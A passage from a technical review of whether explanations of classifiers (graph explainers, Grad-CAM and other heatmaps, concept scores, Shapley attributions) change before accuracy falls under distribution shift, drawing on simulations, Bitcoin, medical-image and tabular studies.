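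Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, turned this into a method for producing almost any heatmap on demand. In one case, they altered a photo of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat, while the network's outputs hardly moved. They also proved a limit for networks with rounded creases. If two inputs p and p₀ give the same output, the explanations h, here gradients scaled to length 1, satisfy

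$$\lVert h(p) - h(p_0)\rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\, d(p, p_0),$$

where λ_max is the strongest curvature of the surface on which the output is constant, and d is the distance between the inputs along that surface. Rounding off the creases when computing the explanation lowers the limit, and in their tests it recovered the original heatmaps.

Training also affects how stable explanations are. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image networks to withstand deliberately misleading inputs. The heatmaps became steadier under noise, but their relative output stability got worse. For plain gradients on a collection of clothing images, it rose from 11.0 to 13.1 (lower is better). This measure divides the change in the explanation by the change in the output, so it may have worsened partly because this kind of training makes the outputs change less.

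Explanation changes caused by curvature also occur on familiar data, and they don't mean that the model is any closer to an error. Ghorbani and colleagues stress that the two heatmaps can both be accurate, each for its own input. Curvature therefore adds to the ordinary variation that a monitor has to distinguish from real drift. A useful early warning has to come from another kind of change, such as a shift from one cue to another.

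### Do real classifiers have fallback cues?

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for alternatives of this sort in the 50,000 validation photos of ImageNet. They divided each photo into 49 patches, blurred or blacked out most of them, and searched for minimal sets of patches on which VGG, an older image network, kept at least 90 percent of its original confidence. About 80 percent of the photos had a sufficient set of ten patches or fewer. In the widest search, 18 percent had two or more sufficient sets with no patch in common, and 31 percent did if the sets could share one patch. (The paper also gives an average of about two separate sets per photo, which doesn't fit those shares.)

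By this test, some photos had a fallback, but most did not. Fallbacks also depend on the network's architecture. Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, found that traditional convolutional networks tend to have several small sets of image parts that are each enough for the network to recognise the image, whereas transformers and ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, combine more parts at once. If that holds up, newer networks may give less of this kind of warning. A second region also doesn't help if the shift damages both, as fog would.

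A fallback may already be active before the main cue disappears. When researchers disable a component of a language model, other components often seem to compensate. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that these components were opposing the disabled one all along, and that disabling it only releases the opposition. The badger's outline is a simpler case, since it contributes 4 both before and after the stripes fade.

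### A graph classifier with a second cue

Szandala and Raczkowski designed their graph simulations to test whether explanations degrade before behaviour when a classifier has other evidence to fall back on. Each graph has 25 nodes, including two seven-node clusters, A and B. In a positive graph, a dense cluster has between about half and nearly all of its possible links, while links elsewhere are rare. Only B is dense in 35 percent of positive graphs, so a classifier that learned only A would miss them.

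Each time step supplies 64 new graphs. Szandala and Raczkowski trained the classifier and the explainer on the first 22 steps, used the next 23 for calibration, and then froze both. In most of the drifts, cluster A erodes from step 55 to about step 79, and cluster B erodes from about step 91 to step 115. Between these two periods, a classifier that can use B should still get the answers right.

The explainer is of a type that *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network* (2020) introduced. It learns, for each link, the probability that the link belongs to a small subgraph that preserves the classifier's prediction. The importance scores at step t are

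$$M_t = \sigma(\ell_t)\odot E_t,$$

where ℓ_t holds the explainer's raw scores, E_t contains 1 for every link that exists and 0 for every link that does not, and ⊙ multiplies the two entry by entry.

The basic drift statistic takes the set K of links that mattered most in the reference period and computes how much of their importance has gone. With v for a link's average importance over a batch,

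$$D(t) = \frac{\sum_{i\in K} v_{\mathrm{ref},i} - \sum_{i\in K} v_{t,i}}{\sum_{i\in K} v_{\mathrm{ref},i}}.$$

A value of 0 means no net loss and 1 means a total loss. The statistic ignores importance that appears on links outside K.

### Two repairs to the drift statistic

Because E_t is a factor in the scores, a link that disappears loses its importance whether or not the classifier ever relied on it. Take a link whose importance is 0.8 whenever it exists. If it exists in every graph at first and in half of them later, its average falls from 0.8 to 0.4, which D registers as a 50 percent loss. The first repair divides by φ, the share of graphs in which the link exists:

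$$c_{t,i} = \frac{v_{t,i}}{\max(\varphi_{t,i},\,\varepsilon)}.$$

The small constant ε prevents division by almost nothing. In the example, 0.4/0.5 is 0.8 again, so the statistic correctly shows no change.

Szandala and Raczkowski tested this repair with a decoy, a third cluster built like A and thinned out on the same schedule but unrelated to the label. When the alarm went off, they ranked links by how much importance each had lost. With the division, 62 percent of the top-ranked links predicted the label. Without it, none did, because the decoy filled the top of the list.

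The other repair deals with identity. The statistic compares "the link between nodes 3 and 8" over time, but node numbers are arbitrary, and in a stream of new graphs they refer to different things each time. Renumbering the nodes, which changes nothing about the data, moved the statistic by 0.69 in the simulations and by 0.83 on real Bitcoin transactions. The repaired version sorts nodes into four bins by how many links they have, and gives each link a role, the pair of bins its two ends fall into. Four bins make ten possible roles. For role ρ, the conditioned importance is

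$$c_t(\rho) = \frac{m_t(\rho)}{\max(\varphi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho),\,\varepsilon_\rho)},$$

where m_t is the total importance of links with that role per graph, and φ_ref is the number of such links per graph in the reference period. Renumbering leaves a node's number of links alone, so it now moves the statistic by exactly 0. The original alarm, which the paper calls the mass channel, computes D from these values for the six most important roles.

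The choice of φ_ref largely undoes the first repair. Because φ_ref is a constant, m_t falls when links disappear, with no matching fall in the denominator. Szandala and Raczkowski chose a constant because dividing by the current number of links also cancels out the loss they wanted to detect. When they divided by the current number instead, on the drift in which A's nodes disappear, the median lead shrank from 13 steps to 6.5. About half of the original lead therefore depends on counting vanished links, which a monitor could do without any explanation. The decoy test doesn't settle the matter, because it used the version indexed by individual links, and a decoy built exactly like A has the same roles as A.

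The second alarm, which the paper calls the distributional channel, converts the role values into shares p_t(ρ) that sum to 1 and measures how far the shares have moved:

$$D_{\mathrm{dist}}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_\rho \big|p_t(\rho) - p_{\mathrm{ref}}(\rho)\big|.$$

### Conformal coverage as the measure of harm

The label sets used to measure coverage come from conformal prediction. It gives each calibration graph the score s = 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier assigned to the correct label. For n such graphs and an allowed miss rate α, the threshold q̂ is the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest score. With 99 graphs and α = 0.1, it is the 90th smallest. The set for a new graph contains every label whose score is at most q̂.

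If the new graph comes from the same distribution as the calibration graphs, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 percent chance of falling within the first 90. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the full proof, which holds however good or bad the classifier is. Under distribution shift, the new graph no longer comes from the same distribution as the calibration graphs, so the guarantee no longer holds.

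At the median q̂ in the simulations, 0.018, a label entered the set only if the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.982. The badger classifier above gives "badger" that probability when the stripes have faded to 0.5. If they fade further, the set no longer contains "badger", although the classifier still correctly answers "badger".

Something similar probably happened in the simulations. When A's nodes disappeared, coverage failed around step 85, a median of 30 steps after the drift began. By then A was gone, but B had not yet begun to erode. The median classifier was still about 96 percent accurate with A deleted from the graphs and B intact, so many of these coverage failures came while nearly all the answers were right.

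### What Szandala and Raczkowski predicted and found

Before the main simulations, the researchers registered a prediction for each of six kinds of change, and for a control in which they expected the alarm to miss real harm. They ran each kind 30 times. The last column of the table shows the results of using both alarms together, which they decided to try after seeing the results in the previous column.

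| Change | What happens | Registered prediction | Original alarm: median lead (runs with a lead) | Both alarms, post hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinning | A's links become sparser | Lead | +9.0 (70%) | +14.5 |
| Removal | A's nodes disappear | Lead | +13.0 (93%) | +13.0 |
| Mixture | A's nodes disappear and irrelevant links appear | Lead | +8.0 (70%) | +8.0 |
| Rewiring | A's links reattach through other nodes | Lead | −14.0 (7%) | +8.5 |
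| Knockout | A and B collapse at once | No lead | −1.0 (3%) | 0.0 |
| Harmless change | Links appear among nodes that don't matter | Silence | No alarms in 30 runs | 1 alarm in 10 fresh runs |
| Background growth | Links multiply everywhere | Harm without an alarm | No alarms in 30 runs | Alarms in 29 of 30 runs |

Five of the six predictions held, and so did the predicted miss. The medians of the three confirmed leads are statistically solid, but individual runs varied widely. The middle half of the leads ranged from 5.5 to 30 steps in the removal runs, and from a lag of 2 steps to a lead of about 23 in the mixture runs.

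The original alarm passed both negative controls, knockout and the harmless change. However, the lack of alarms in the harmless runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because that change adds links and the alarm responds to lost importance. A harder test would have removed links that the classifier did not need.

Background growth in a graph is like glare in the badger example. The share of random links rises from 6 to 10 percent, which harms the classifier but doesn't make the links that mattered before any less important.

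The failed prediction concerned rewiring (ADD in the paper). Links are assigned to roles by how many links their ends have. The new links fall into the same role as the ones they replace, so the role's total importance barely changes. Szandala and Raczkowski also tried coarser and finer roles, and the median lead stayed at −14 with 6 roles and was −18 with 21.

The distributional channel recovered a lead here. Szandala and Raczkowski tested its threshold fairly, choosing it on 20 of the harmless runs and checking it on the other ten. But the rewiring result did not get a fair test, because they invented the channel to fix a failure on this kind of drift and then measured it on the same kind. When they raised the pair's threshold until it gave no alarm in any of the 30 harmless runs, the rewiring lead fell to 4 steps. Testing on other drifts of this type, chosen in advance, would show whether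 the repair generalises.

The confirmed leads persist on larger graphs. With clusters kept at seven nodes and graphs enlarged to 50, 70 and 100 nodes, the median lead for removal was 20.5, 15.5 and 17.5 steps respectively, and the controls gave no signal. Rewiring stayed negative at every size. Simple statistics on the graph's links, which use no explanation, gave leads of similar length.

### The lead depends on the fallback

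The most informative result comes from differences between the 30 classifiers, which had the same design and the same kind of training data. Chance in training left some better than others at using B. Szandala and Raczkowski measured this before any drift by deleting cluster A from the reference graphs and recording each classifier's accuracy. Eighteen classifiers exceeded 0.96, the threshold they had set in advance.

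For those 18, the median lead was 29 steps under the removal drift, 20.5 under thinning and 14 under the mixture. Every run under the removal drift had a lead. For the other 12, the median over the same drifts was −3.5 steps, and fewer than half the runs had a lead. The paper concludes that without a fallback there is no forewarning. That probably overstates the contrast. The median classifier scored 0.964, barely above the cutoff, so many of the 12 may have had a fallback that was only slightly weaker. But a slightly weaker fallback can matter a lot when a probability of 0.97 already counts as a miss.

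The timing fits the same account. In ten runs, the importance scores moved one or two steps after A stopped being useful, and never before. Accuracy fell within a step of the last useful cluster vanishing, a median of 33 steps after A stopped being useful. So the explanation changed shortly after the classifier did, and long before accuracy fell.

A model's owner can run the deletion test before deploying the model, but only with labelled data and a good guess about which cue will erode. For the animal classifier, the owner could paint out the stripes in old badger photos and count how many it still gets right. The owner wouldn't think to do this for a cue they didn't know the classifier used.

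Szandala and Raczkowski also report that the lead grows with the transition, the time from the start of the drift to the coverage failure. Across 150 runs of the five harmful drifts in their main set, with both alarms running, the rank correlation between the two was 0.79. Much of this arises because both periods end at the coverage failure, so a later failure lengthens both. If alarm times and failure times were independent, equally spread out and roughly bell-shaped, the correlation would still be about 0.69. The observed figure is higher, and it reaches 0.93 within the removal runs and 0.95 within the mixture runs. One would expect this if the alarm went off at much the same point in every run and the lead depended mostly on how long coverage then held. This supports the idea that the drift's pace limits the warning, but the split between classifiers is better evidence for the fallback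 itself.

### Bitcoin transactions

The real-world test used data from Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*. They released a network of 203,769 transactions over 49 time steps about two weeks apart, with 2 percent labelled illicit and 21 percent lawful. A darknet market closed at step 43, and every classifier they tried did poorly afterwards, including one retrained after each step with the correct labels.

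Szandala and Raczkowski made a small graph from each transaction and its neighbours up to two links away. They trained on steps 1 to 12, calibrated on steps 13 to 25 and monitored from step 26. They repeated the procedure 15 times, and neither explanation alarm went off before or at the shutdown in any repetition. Importance on the usual roles rose while coverage of the illicit transactions collapsed.

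They treat the shutdown, like the knockout, as a sudden event that leaves no time for a warning. But in their own results, with a separate threshold for each class, coverage of illicit transactions failed in 14 of the 15 repetitions, a median of three steps (about six weeks) before the shutdown. Some of the decline therefore began before the shutdown, and the alarms missed that too.

Researchers also disagree about what kind of shift it was. Maganti's *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) attributes the collapse mainly to label shift, because the illicit share of labelled transactions fell from 11.1 percent at step 42 to 1.8 percent at step 43. But if illicit transactions became rarer and still looked the same, a frozen classifier should recognise the same fraction of them. The fall in illicit coverage from 68 to 8 percent fits better with Szandala and Raczkowski's view that the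 new illicit transactions looked different. Neither reading is certain, because there were only 18 labelled illicit transactions at step 43 and three at step 46.

Maganti also found that a common type of graph network had a higher F1 score on this data with randomly shuffled links (0.38) than with the real ones (0.29). If the links are that unhelpful, importance scores for links may be a poor warning sign.

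The shutdown was not the gradual change that Szandala and Raczkowski's account requires, so they created one. They drew transactions at random from the calibration period to make a 90-step stream with no natural drift, then altered it in two stages. First they removed the best-connected node from more and more of the graphs, but never the transaction to be classified. Later they copied the features of lawful transactions into illicit ones, as a criminal might try to do. The original alarm went off during the first stage in all 15 repetitions. Accuracy measurably fell in 14, and the alarm came first in 13 of these, with a median lead of 27 steps over the 14. They used accuracy because the coverage threshold for illicit transactions had risen so high that the sets almost never excluded that label. The alarm never went off in 15 unaltered streams, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate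 of up to 18 percent.

Much of this lead comes from when Szandala and Raczkowski introduced each change. The alarm responded to the missing nodes, but most of the harm was meant to come from the copied features, which they introduced later. The unaltered streams don't show what the alarm would do if well-connected nodes disappeared and no disguised transactions followed. Given how the statistic works, the alarm would probably still go off, falsely. The result does show that the alarm can work on real graphs without retuning. The paper acknowledges that it is still untested whether the alarm gives warning of harm that develops gradually by itself on real data.

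### Why a counterfactual explainer gave no lead

Some explanations stay the same when a model starts using different cues. A counterfactual explanation identifies the smallest change to the input that would change the answer. For graphs, *CF-GNNExplainer* (Lucic, ter Hoeve et al., 2021) looks for the fewest links whose deletion changes the prediction, and on the datasets it tested, it needed to delete fewer than three on average.

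Szandala and Raczkowski tried a link-deletion score of this kind in ten runs. It changed a median of 7 steps after behaviour failed, and in no run did it change first. In the corresponding comparison, their usual importance scores changed before behaviour failed in all ten runs, by a median of 24.5 steps, and so did a gradient-based score, by 22. Szandala and Raczkowski explain that the counterfactual score follows flips in the prediction, so it has the same slack as the prediction.

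The size of the deletion probably matters as well. An intact cluster of seven nodes has up to 21 links, so deleting one or two changes very little. The score can start to move only when the graph is close to the boundary. In the badger example, deleting a whole cue can change the answer earlier. When both cues are clear, deleting the outline doesn't change the answer, because the score is still 2. Once the stripes have faded below 0.5, the same deletion flips the answer. A counterfactual explanation that deleted whole cues would therefore change halfway through the fading of the stripes, while the classifier was still right.

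## Do heatmaps for image classifiers change before accuracy falls?

When the task is easy and the damage to the photos is mild, explanations of image classifiers often change while accuracy is still flat. On harder tasks, both have usually started to degrade at the lightest damage researchers test, so which degrades first is unknown.

In their graph simulations, Szandala and Raczkowski could choose which cue to erode. Researchers can rarely do this with photos, so they instead damage the images by known amounts. They then compare each damaged photo's heatmap with that of the clean original and plot the similarity alongside the classifier's accuracy.

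### How Grad-CAM differs from pixel-level heatmaps

Many of these experiments use Grad-CAM, which scores regions rather than single pixels. The late layers of an image network produce feature maps, small grids that record how strongly each learned pattern appears in each part of the photo. Write A_k(u) for the value of feature map k in cell u, n for the number of cells and s for the network's score for the class in question. Grad-CAM first gives each map a weight, the average effect of its cells on the class score:

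$$w_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\frac{\partial s}{\partial A_k(u)}.$$

It then adds up the weighted maps, replaces negative totals with zero, and enlarges the result to the size of the photo:

$$G(u) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(u)\Big).$$

For a photo 224 pixels wide, the last grid of a standard ResNet has 7 by 7 cells. A Grad-CAM heatmap from that layer has only 49 values, while Integrated Gradients scores all 50,176 pixels. Noise that varies from pixel to pixel partly averages out over a cell, so Grad-CAM should be steadier whatever the network is doing. But coarse cells can also hide a change in what the network relies on. If the animal classifier switched from the badger's stripes to an outline that runs through the same cells, the heatmap might barely change.

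The top regions of two unrelated heatmaps would still overlap by chance, which sets a floor for the overlap score. If each region covers a fraction q of the photo, two unrelated regions would on average have q² of the photo in common and together cover 2q − q², so their Jaccard overlap would be about q/(2 − q). That is 0.14 for the top quarter of the photo and 0.05 for the top tenth. The floor is probably higher for real heatmaps, because photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

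### What can make a heatmap alarm look early

A heatmap alarm can look early simply because the experiment defines failure too late. Suppose an experiment on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, counted a classifier as failing once its accuracy fell to chance, or 10 percent. If the classifier's accuracy was normally 90 percent, an alarm that sounded at 50 percent would count as early, even though the classifier's owner would have wanted to know when accuracy fell by the first five points.

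Pictures without a clean original cause a different problem, because their heatmaps can be compared only with those for unrelated pictures. If the same experiment included photos of house numbers, the overlap should be low even if every heatmap were perfectly faithful. The classifier would also get every one of these photos wrong, because it has no label for house numbers. Low overlap and failure would then occur together because of how the experiment was set up. Corrupted photos are better evidence because each can be compared with its clean version.

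### Malaria cells under noise and blur

The malaria study by Kanamugire and Djoumessi used 100 images of blood cells, half of them infected, and three kinds of image corruption. Gaussian noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, salt-and-pepper noise replaces random pixels with extreme values, and blur smears neighbouring pixels together. The networks were ResNet-18, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet-B0 and the transformer ViT-B/16.

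The researchers conclude that confidence falls faster than accuracy for every network and corruption. Their tables support this for salt-and-pepper noise but not for heavy Gaussian noise. The table below shows how many percentage points each measure fell from its starting value.

| Network | Salt-and-pepper noise on 10% of pixels: accuracy / confidence | Heaviest Gaussian noise: accuracy / confidence |
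|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 5 / 9 | 27 / 12 |
| MobileNetV3 | 1 / 5 | 30 / 24 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5 / 17 | 49 / 28 |
| ViT-B/16 | 1 / 5 | 43 / 15 |

The paper's definition of confidence also conflicts with a value it reports. It defines confidence as the probability that the network gives to the correct label. With only two labels, a wrong answer means that the correct label got less than 0.5. Under the heaviest Gaussian noise, the transformer was right about 57 cells in 100, so its average confidence could be at most 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.5, or 0.785. The paper reports 0.826. The reported values are more likely to be the probability of whichever label the network chose.

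Kanamugire and Djoumessi found that Grad-CAM's stability closely follows confidence. For the three convolutional networks, the rank correlation between heatmaps for clean and damaged images stayed above 0.9 under mild damage and declined as the damage grew. Yet they also conclude that explanations become unreliable at realistic noise levels "even when predictions remain accurate".

Both statements can be true, but only over a narrow range. Under salt-and-pepper noise, ResNet-18 still had perfect accuracy when its confidence had fallen to 0.934. If its heatmaps followed confidence, they had changed slightly by then. The researchers' most detailed example, which uses Gaussian noise, suggests the opposite. At a noise level of 0.05, Grad-CAM still marked the same region, though more faintly and over a wider area. It moved away from that region at 0.5, where the three convolutional networks had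 already lost 27 to 49 points of accuracy.

The comparison between networks also suggests that heatmap stability and accuracy fall together. EfficientNet had the least stable heatmaps overall and was the least accurate of the four networks at the heaviest level of every corruption. Blur did the least harm to heatmaps and, for the most part, to accuracy.

The blur steps are too coarse to show whether heatmaps change before accuracy falls. All four networks lost between 6 and 11 points of accuracy at the lightest blur, so any earlier change in the heatmaps would have happened at a level lighter than any tested. Finer steps would help. More images would too, since one misread cell moves accuracy by a full point.

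The study also doesn't show whether the heatmaps got worse or only changed. Kanamugire and Djoumessi tested faithfulness by revealing or covering patches of the image in order of importance and recording the network's response. All their explanation methods did better than a random order. But they ran this test only on undamaged images, so the evidence for damaged images covers only stability.

### Ten explanation methods on medical images

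Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, tested ten explanation methods on eight networks and three collections of images (skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays). They reduced the contrast, compressed the images as JPEGs, or added speckle, a grainy noise. They applied each kind of damage at only one strength, so the study cannot show how heatmaps and accuracy change as the damage increases, but it can show how much the heatmaps changed when accuracy held and when it fell.

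They also attacked the explanations. The attack adjusts an image step by step to lower the scores of the pixels that the original heatmap ranked highest. It can change each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels, and it keeps only versions that don't change the predicted label. The table shows the results for ResNet-50 on skin lesions, where accuracy on undamaged images was 91 percent. Similarity is structural similarity, where 1 means the heatmaps are identical.

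| Damage | Accuracy | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced contrast | 90% | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| JPEG compression | 77% | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.61 |
| Speckle | 73% | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Deliberate attack | labels held fixed | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Reducing contrast lowered accuracy by one point. Someone using only Integrated Gradients would conclude that the explanations had changed long before behaviour did, but the Grad-CAM heatmaps changed little. Part of the difference arises because Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, which lower contrast changes directly. Its scores would therefore change even if the network responded to every pixel exactly as before.

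The deliberate attack can't show whether heatmaps change before accuracy falls, because it is designed to keep the predicted label the same. Ordinary JPEG compression changed Integrated Gradients heatmaps more than the attack did, but the predicted label also changed for some of the compressed images.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients over several noisy copies of an image, and Repetto and colleagues rank it as the most robust method overall for convolutional networks. But its heatmap similarity in their table is the same whether the network lost 1 point of accuracy or 18, so it is useless as a warning that accuracy will fall. The most likely reason is that SmoothGrad draws new random noise each time, so even two heatmaps of the same image would differ by about this much.

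EigenCAM has a similar weakness. It builds its heatmap from the main pattern in the network's activations, without reference to any class. Sarkar and colleagues found that its heatmaps stayed almost the same even when noise changed the predicted label. They tested three severity levels, but the published scores for medium and high are identical to three decimals for every method and corruption, so the scores don't provide a usable severity curve.

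### Grad-CAM follows large losses of accuracy

Grad-CAM's heatmap similarity tracks the loss of accuracy more closely than SmoothGrad's. Across the 36 combinations of convolutional network, image collection and natural damage in the published tables of Repetto and colleagues, the correlation between similarity and accuracy loss is −0.70 for Grad-CAM and −0.08 for SmoothGrad.

| Loss of accuracy | Combinations | Grad-CAM similarity |
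|---|---|---|
| 10 points or more | 13 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| 3 to 8 points | 11 | 0.54 to 0.90 |
| 2 points or less | 12 | 0.80 to 0.96 in ten, 0.60 and 0.64 in the others |

An alarm at 0.75 would have caught every large loss of accuracy and given false alarms in two of the twelve harmless cases. This makes the alarm look more reliable than it is, because the threshold comes from the same data. The alarm would have missed most of the moderate losses. On retinal scans with speckle, for example, ResNet-50 lost 6 points of accuracy while its heatmaps stayed at 0.90.

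The comparison covers all the test images, including those whose predicted label changed and whose heatmap should therefore change too. This explains some of the link with accuracy, but probably not all of it. Speckle lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on skin lesions by 18 points. If the heatmaps for 18 percent of images had nothing in common with the originals, and the rest kept the similarity of 0.92 they had under reduced contrast, the average would be 0.75. The actual figure was 0.68, so heatmaps seem to have changed on other images too, unless many more labels flipped than the net loss in accuracy suggests.

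*AR2* (2025) offers further evidence that heatmaps and accuracy change together. It presents a method for repairing convolutional networks that lose accuracy on corrupted images. It reports that corruption shifts class activation maps, the family of heatmaps that includes Grad-CAM, and that these shifts correlate strongly with lost accuracy. After repair, the heatmaps stayed on the relevant parts of the image and accuracy on corrupted images improved.

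The two false alarms in the table above show that the relationship between heatmap similarity and accuracy depends on the network and the type of damage. When contrast was reduced in skin lesion images, ConvNeXt kept its accuracy of 93 percent while its Grad-CAM similarity fell to 0.60. Similarity for the three older convolutional networks was 0.86 to 0.92, with almost the same effect on accuracy. The other false alarm was VGG16 on compressed X-rays, where accuracy rose from 95 to 96 percent while similarity fell to 0.64. A threshold that works for one network may therefore be wrong for its replacement.

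Transformers need other explanation methods, and the results again depend on which one is used. Repetto and colleagues used AttnLRP, which passes the output's score back through the network layer by layer, and LibraGrad, which corrects the gradients in transformers before drawing the heatmap. Reducing the contrast of retinal scans lowered one transformer's accuracy from 93 to 91 percent. Heatmap similarity was 0.88 with AttnLRP and 0.54 with LibraGrad.

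The researchers also propose a measure of their own, which they call agreement. It averages each heatmap over squares of 3 by 3 pixels, scales the result to sum to 1, and compares the two resulting distributions D₁ and D₂:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \Big[H\Big(\tfrac{D_1 + D_2}{2}\Big) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(D_1) - \tfrac{1}{2}H(D_2)\Big],$$

where H is entropy in bits. The measure has the advantage that a small movement of the bright patch costs less than it does under a pixel-by-pixel comparison. It runs from 0 to 1, but its floor is high. If the smoothed scores in two unrelated heatmaps each followed an exponential distribution, their agreement would still be about 0.72. Integrated Gradients scored 0.61 under JPEG compression, which looks like moderate agreement and may be none at all.

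### Concept explanations at five severities

The most detailed pair of curves comes from explanations based on concepts rather than heatmaps. In *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild*, Zhang, Prasse and colleagues (2026) studied networks that have these explanations built in. The image encoder CLIP first turns the photo into a list of numbers. A second layer converts these into scores for a set of concepts, such as a striped face, and a simple linear classifier picks the label from those scores alone. The concept with the highest score is the model's main explanation.

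In a model that classifies from concept scores, the explanation is computed before the answer, whereas a heatmap is computed after it. This order doesn't determine whether the explanation or the answer degrades first as damage increases, because the final classifier may give the same answer even when the concept scores change a good deal.

Zhang and colleagues tested three such models under ten corruptions, each at five severities, and recorded both curves. The table shows how fog on CIFAR-10 photos affected two of the models. DCBM takes its concepts from clusters of image crops, and the Label-free model takes them from written names.

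| Severity of fog | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCBM: accuracy | 95% | 95% | 93% | 91% | 87% | 74% |
| DCBM: photos whose top concept changed | 0% | 43% | 67% | 78% | 86% | 94% |
| DCBM: rank correlation of all concepts | 1 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Label-free: accuracy | 95% | 94% | 93% | 91% | 88% | 76% |
| Label-free: photos whose top concept changed | 0% | 25% | 42% | 53% | 63% | 80% |

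This is the clearest case of explanations changing first. At the mildest level, DCBM's top concept changed in 43 percent of photos, while accuracy did not measurably change. The size of the change depends on the measure, though, because the ranking of all the concepts stayed close to the original, with a correlation of 0.91. When several concepts have nearly equal scores, a trivial disturbance can change which one ranks first but have little effect on a classifier that adds up all the scores.

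DCBM is especially prone to this. In its ImageNet version, the scores of 2,048 concepts sum to 1, and a typical concept's score varies by only about 0.00001 from photo to photo. The model then divides each score by its usual variation, which magnifies tiny changes. In one photo of a cockatoo, removing random pixels lowered the top concept's raw score from 0.00066 to 0.00058. After the division, the score fell from 4.4 to 1.6, and the label changed to "American egret". The overall size and spread of the raw scores barely moved even under the heaviest damage, so a monitor that tracked either one would have missed such changes.

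The experiment has no control that makes a harmless change to the photo. Comparing a clean photo with itself always gives a change of exactly 0 percent, so any disturbance moves the explanation curve. Judging whether 43 percent is alarming would require knowing how often a slightly different crop changes the top concept.

### Easier tasks leave more room for a warning

The same study shows how much the order of explanation change and accuracy loss depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, the mildest level of six of the ten corruptions left DCBM's accuracy within two points of its clean value but changed the top concept in 43 to 81 percent of photos, depending on the corruption. The mildest level of every corruption lowered accuracy by at least 5 points on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and by at least 13 points on CUB, a collection of 200 bird species.

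This fits the idea of slack. A truck in light fog still looks nothing like a frog, so the correct label's score can fall a lot and still be the highest. Two similar sparrows may differ only in a few feathers, so a small drop is enough to make the classifier mistake one for the other. An early warning is therefore easiest to find on simple benchmarks such as CIFAR-10. A wildlife classifier with 182 species is probably closer to the bird collection than to CIFAR-10.

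Whether the explanation changes before accuracy falls also depends on the type of corruption, even on the easy task. At the mildest level, Gaussian noise changed DCBM's top concept in 92 percent of CIFAR-10 photos and lowered accuracy by 14 points. Covering a patch of the photo, also at the mildest level, changed the top concept in 79 percent but lowered accuracy by only 2 points. Severity levels aren't matched across corruptions, so these figures show that the effects differ but not how much they would differ at equal strength.

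Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the unstable concepts contribute to the errors. They measured how far each concept's score moved under corruption, removed the least stable concepts, and retrained the final classifier on clean photos. On moderately damaged photos, accuracy rose by 0.7 to 1.3 points on ImageNet and by 1.8 to 9.5 points on the birds. Keeping a random set of the same size never helped. For DCBM on the birds, keeping only a quarter of the concepts gave the largest gain but lowered accuracy on clean photos by half a point. At least some of the drift in these explanations therefore comes from concepts that also contribute to the classifier's errors.

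## Does attribution drift warn of failure in models of tabular data?

In models of tabular data, attribution drift is a good sign that something the model relies on has changed. There is little evidence that the drift comes before a loss of accuracy, and in several experiments one occurred without the other.

Tables of loans, card payments or hospital visits usually carry dates, so researchers can track a model as time passes rather than damage its inputs in steps, as they do with photos. In *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024) note that Amazon and Google already offer services that monitor feature attributions for changes that may indicate falling performance, but that it is unclear when such a change reliably signals a drop. Szandala and Raczkowski point out that earlier studies asked whether attributions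 change, not whether they change before the model's behaviour does.

### How the explanation shift detector works

Mougan and colleagues define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's explanations on its training data and their distribution on new data. Their detector works in four steps:

1. Train the model f as usual, but hold back some data from the same source.
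2. Compute Shapley values for the held-back rows and for the new rows. Each row becomes a list of attributions, one per feature.
3. Label the held-back rows 0 and the new rows 1, and train a second classifier, g, to tell them apart from the attributions alone.
4. Test g on rows it has not seen, and record the area under its ROC curve (AUC).

The AUC is the chance that g scores a random new row higher than a random held-back row. A value of 0.5 means g does no better than chance at separating the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. Step 1 uses held-back rows because a model may behave differently on the rows it trained on than on any fresh ones, and that difference would look like a shift.

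If g is a linear classifier, its coefficients also show which features changed. In one test, Mougan and colleagues trained a model on Californian census data from 2014 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to data from 2018. The explanations changed least in California and most in Puerto Rico, where the change came mainly from place of birth.

### Inputs, explanations and predictions can shift separately

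Suppose the right answer equals the first feature, Y = X₁, and the model has learned this exactly. Adding the second feature to any set of known features leaves the expected output unchanged, so every term in its Shapley value is zero. The second feature can then shift by any amount without changing an attribution or causing an error. A detector that monitors the inputs would raise a false alarm, but the explanation detector would not. Mougan and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 50,000 rows. They raised an irrelevant feature by 1 and detected a change in that feature but none in the predictions or attributions.

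Explanations can also shift while predictions do not. In the earlier example, a model adds two numbers whose ranges then swap. The first number's attribution lies between −0.5 and 0.5 on the training data and between 0.5 and 1.5 on the new data, so the detector would raise a false alarm with an AUC of 1.

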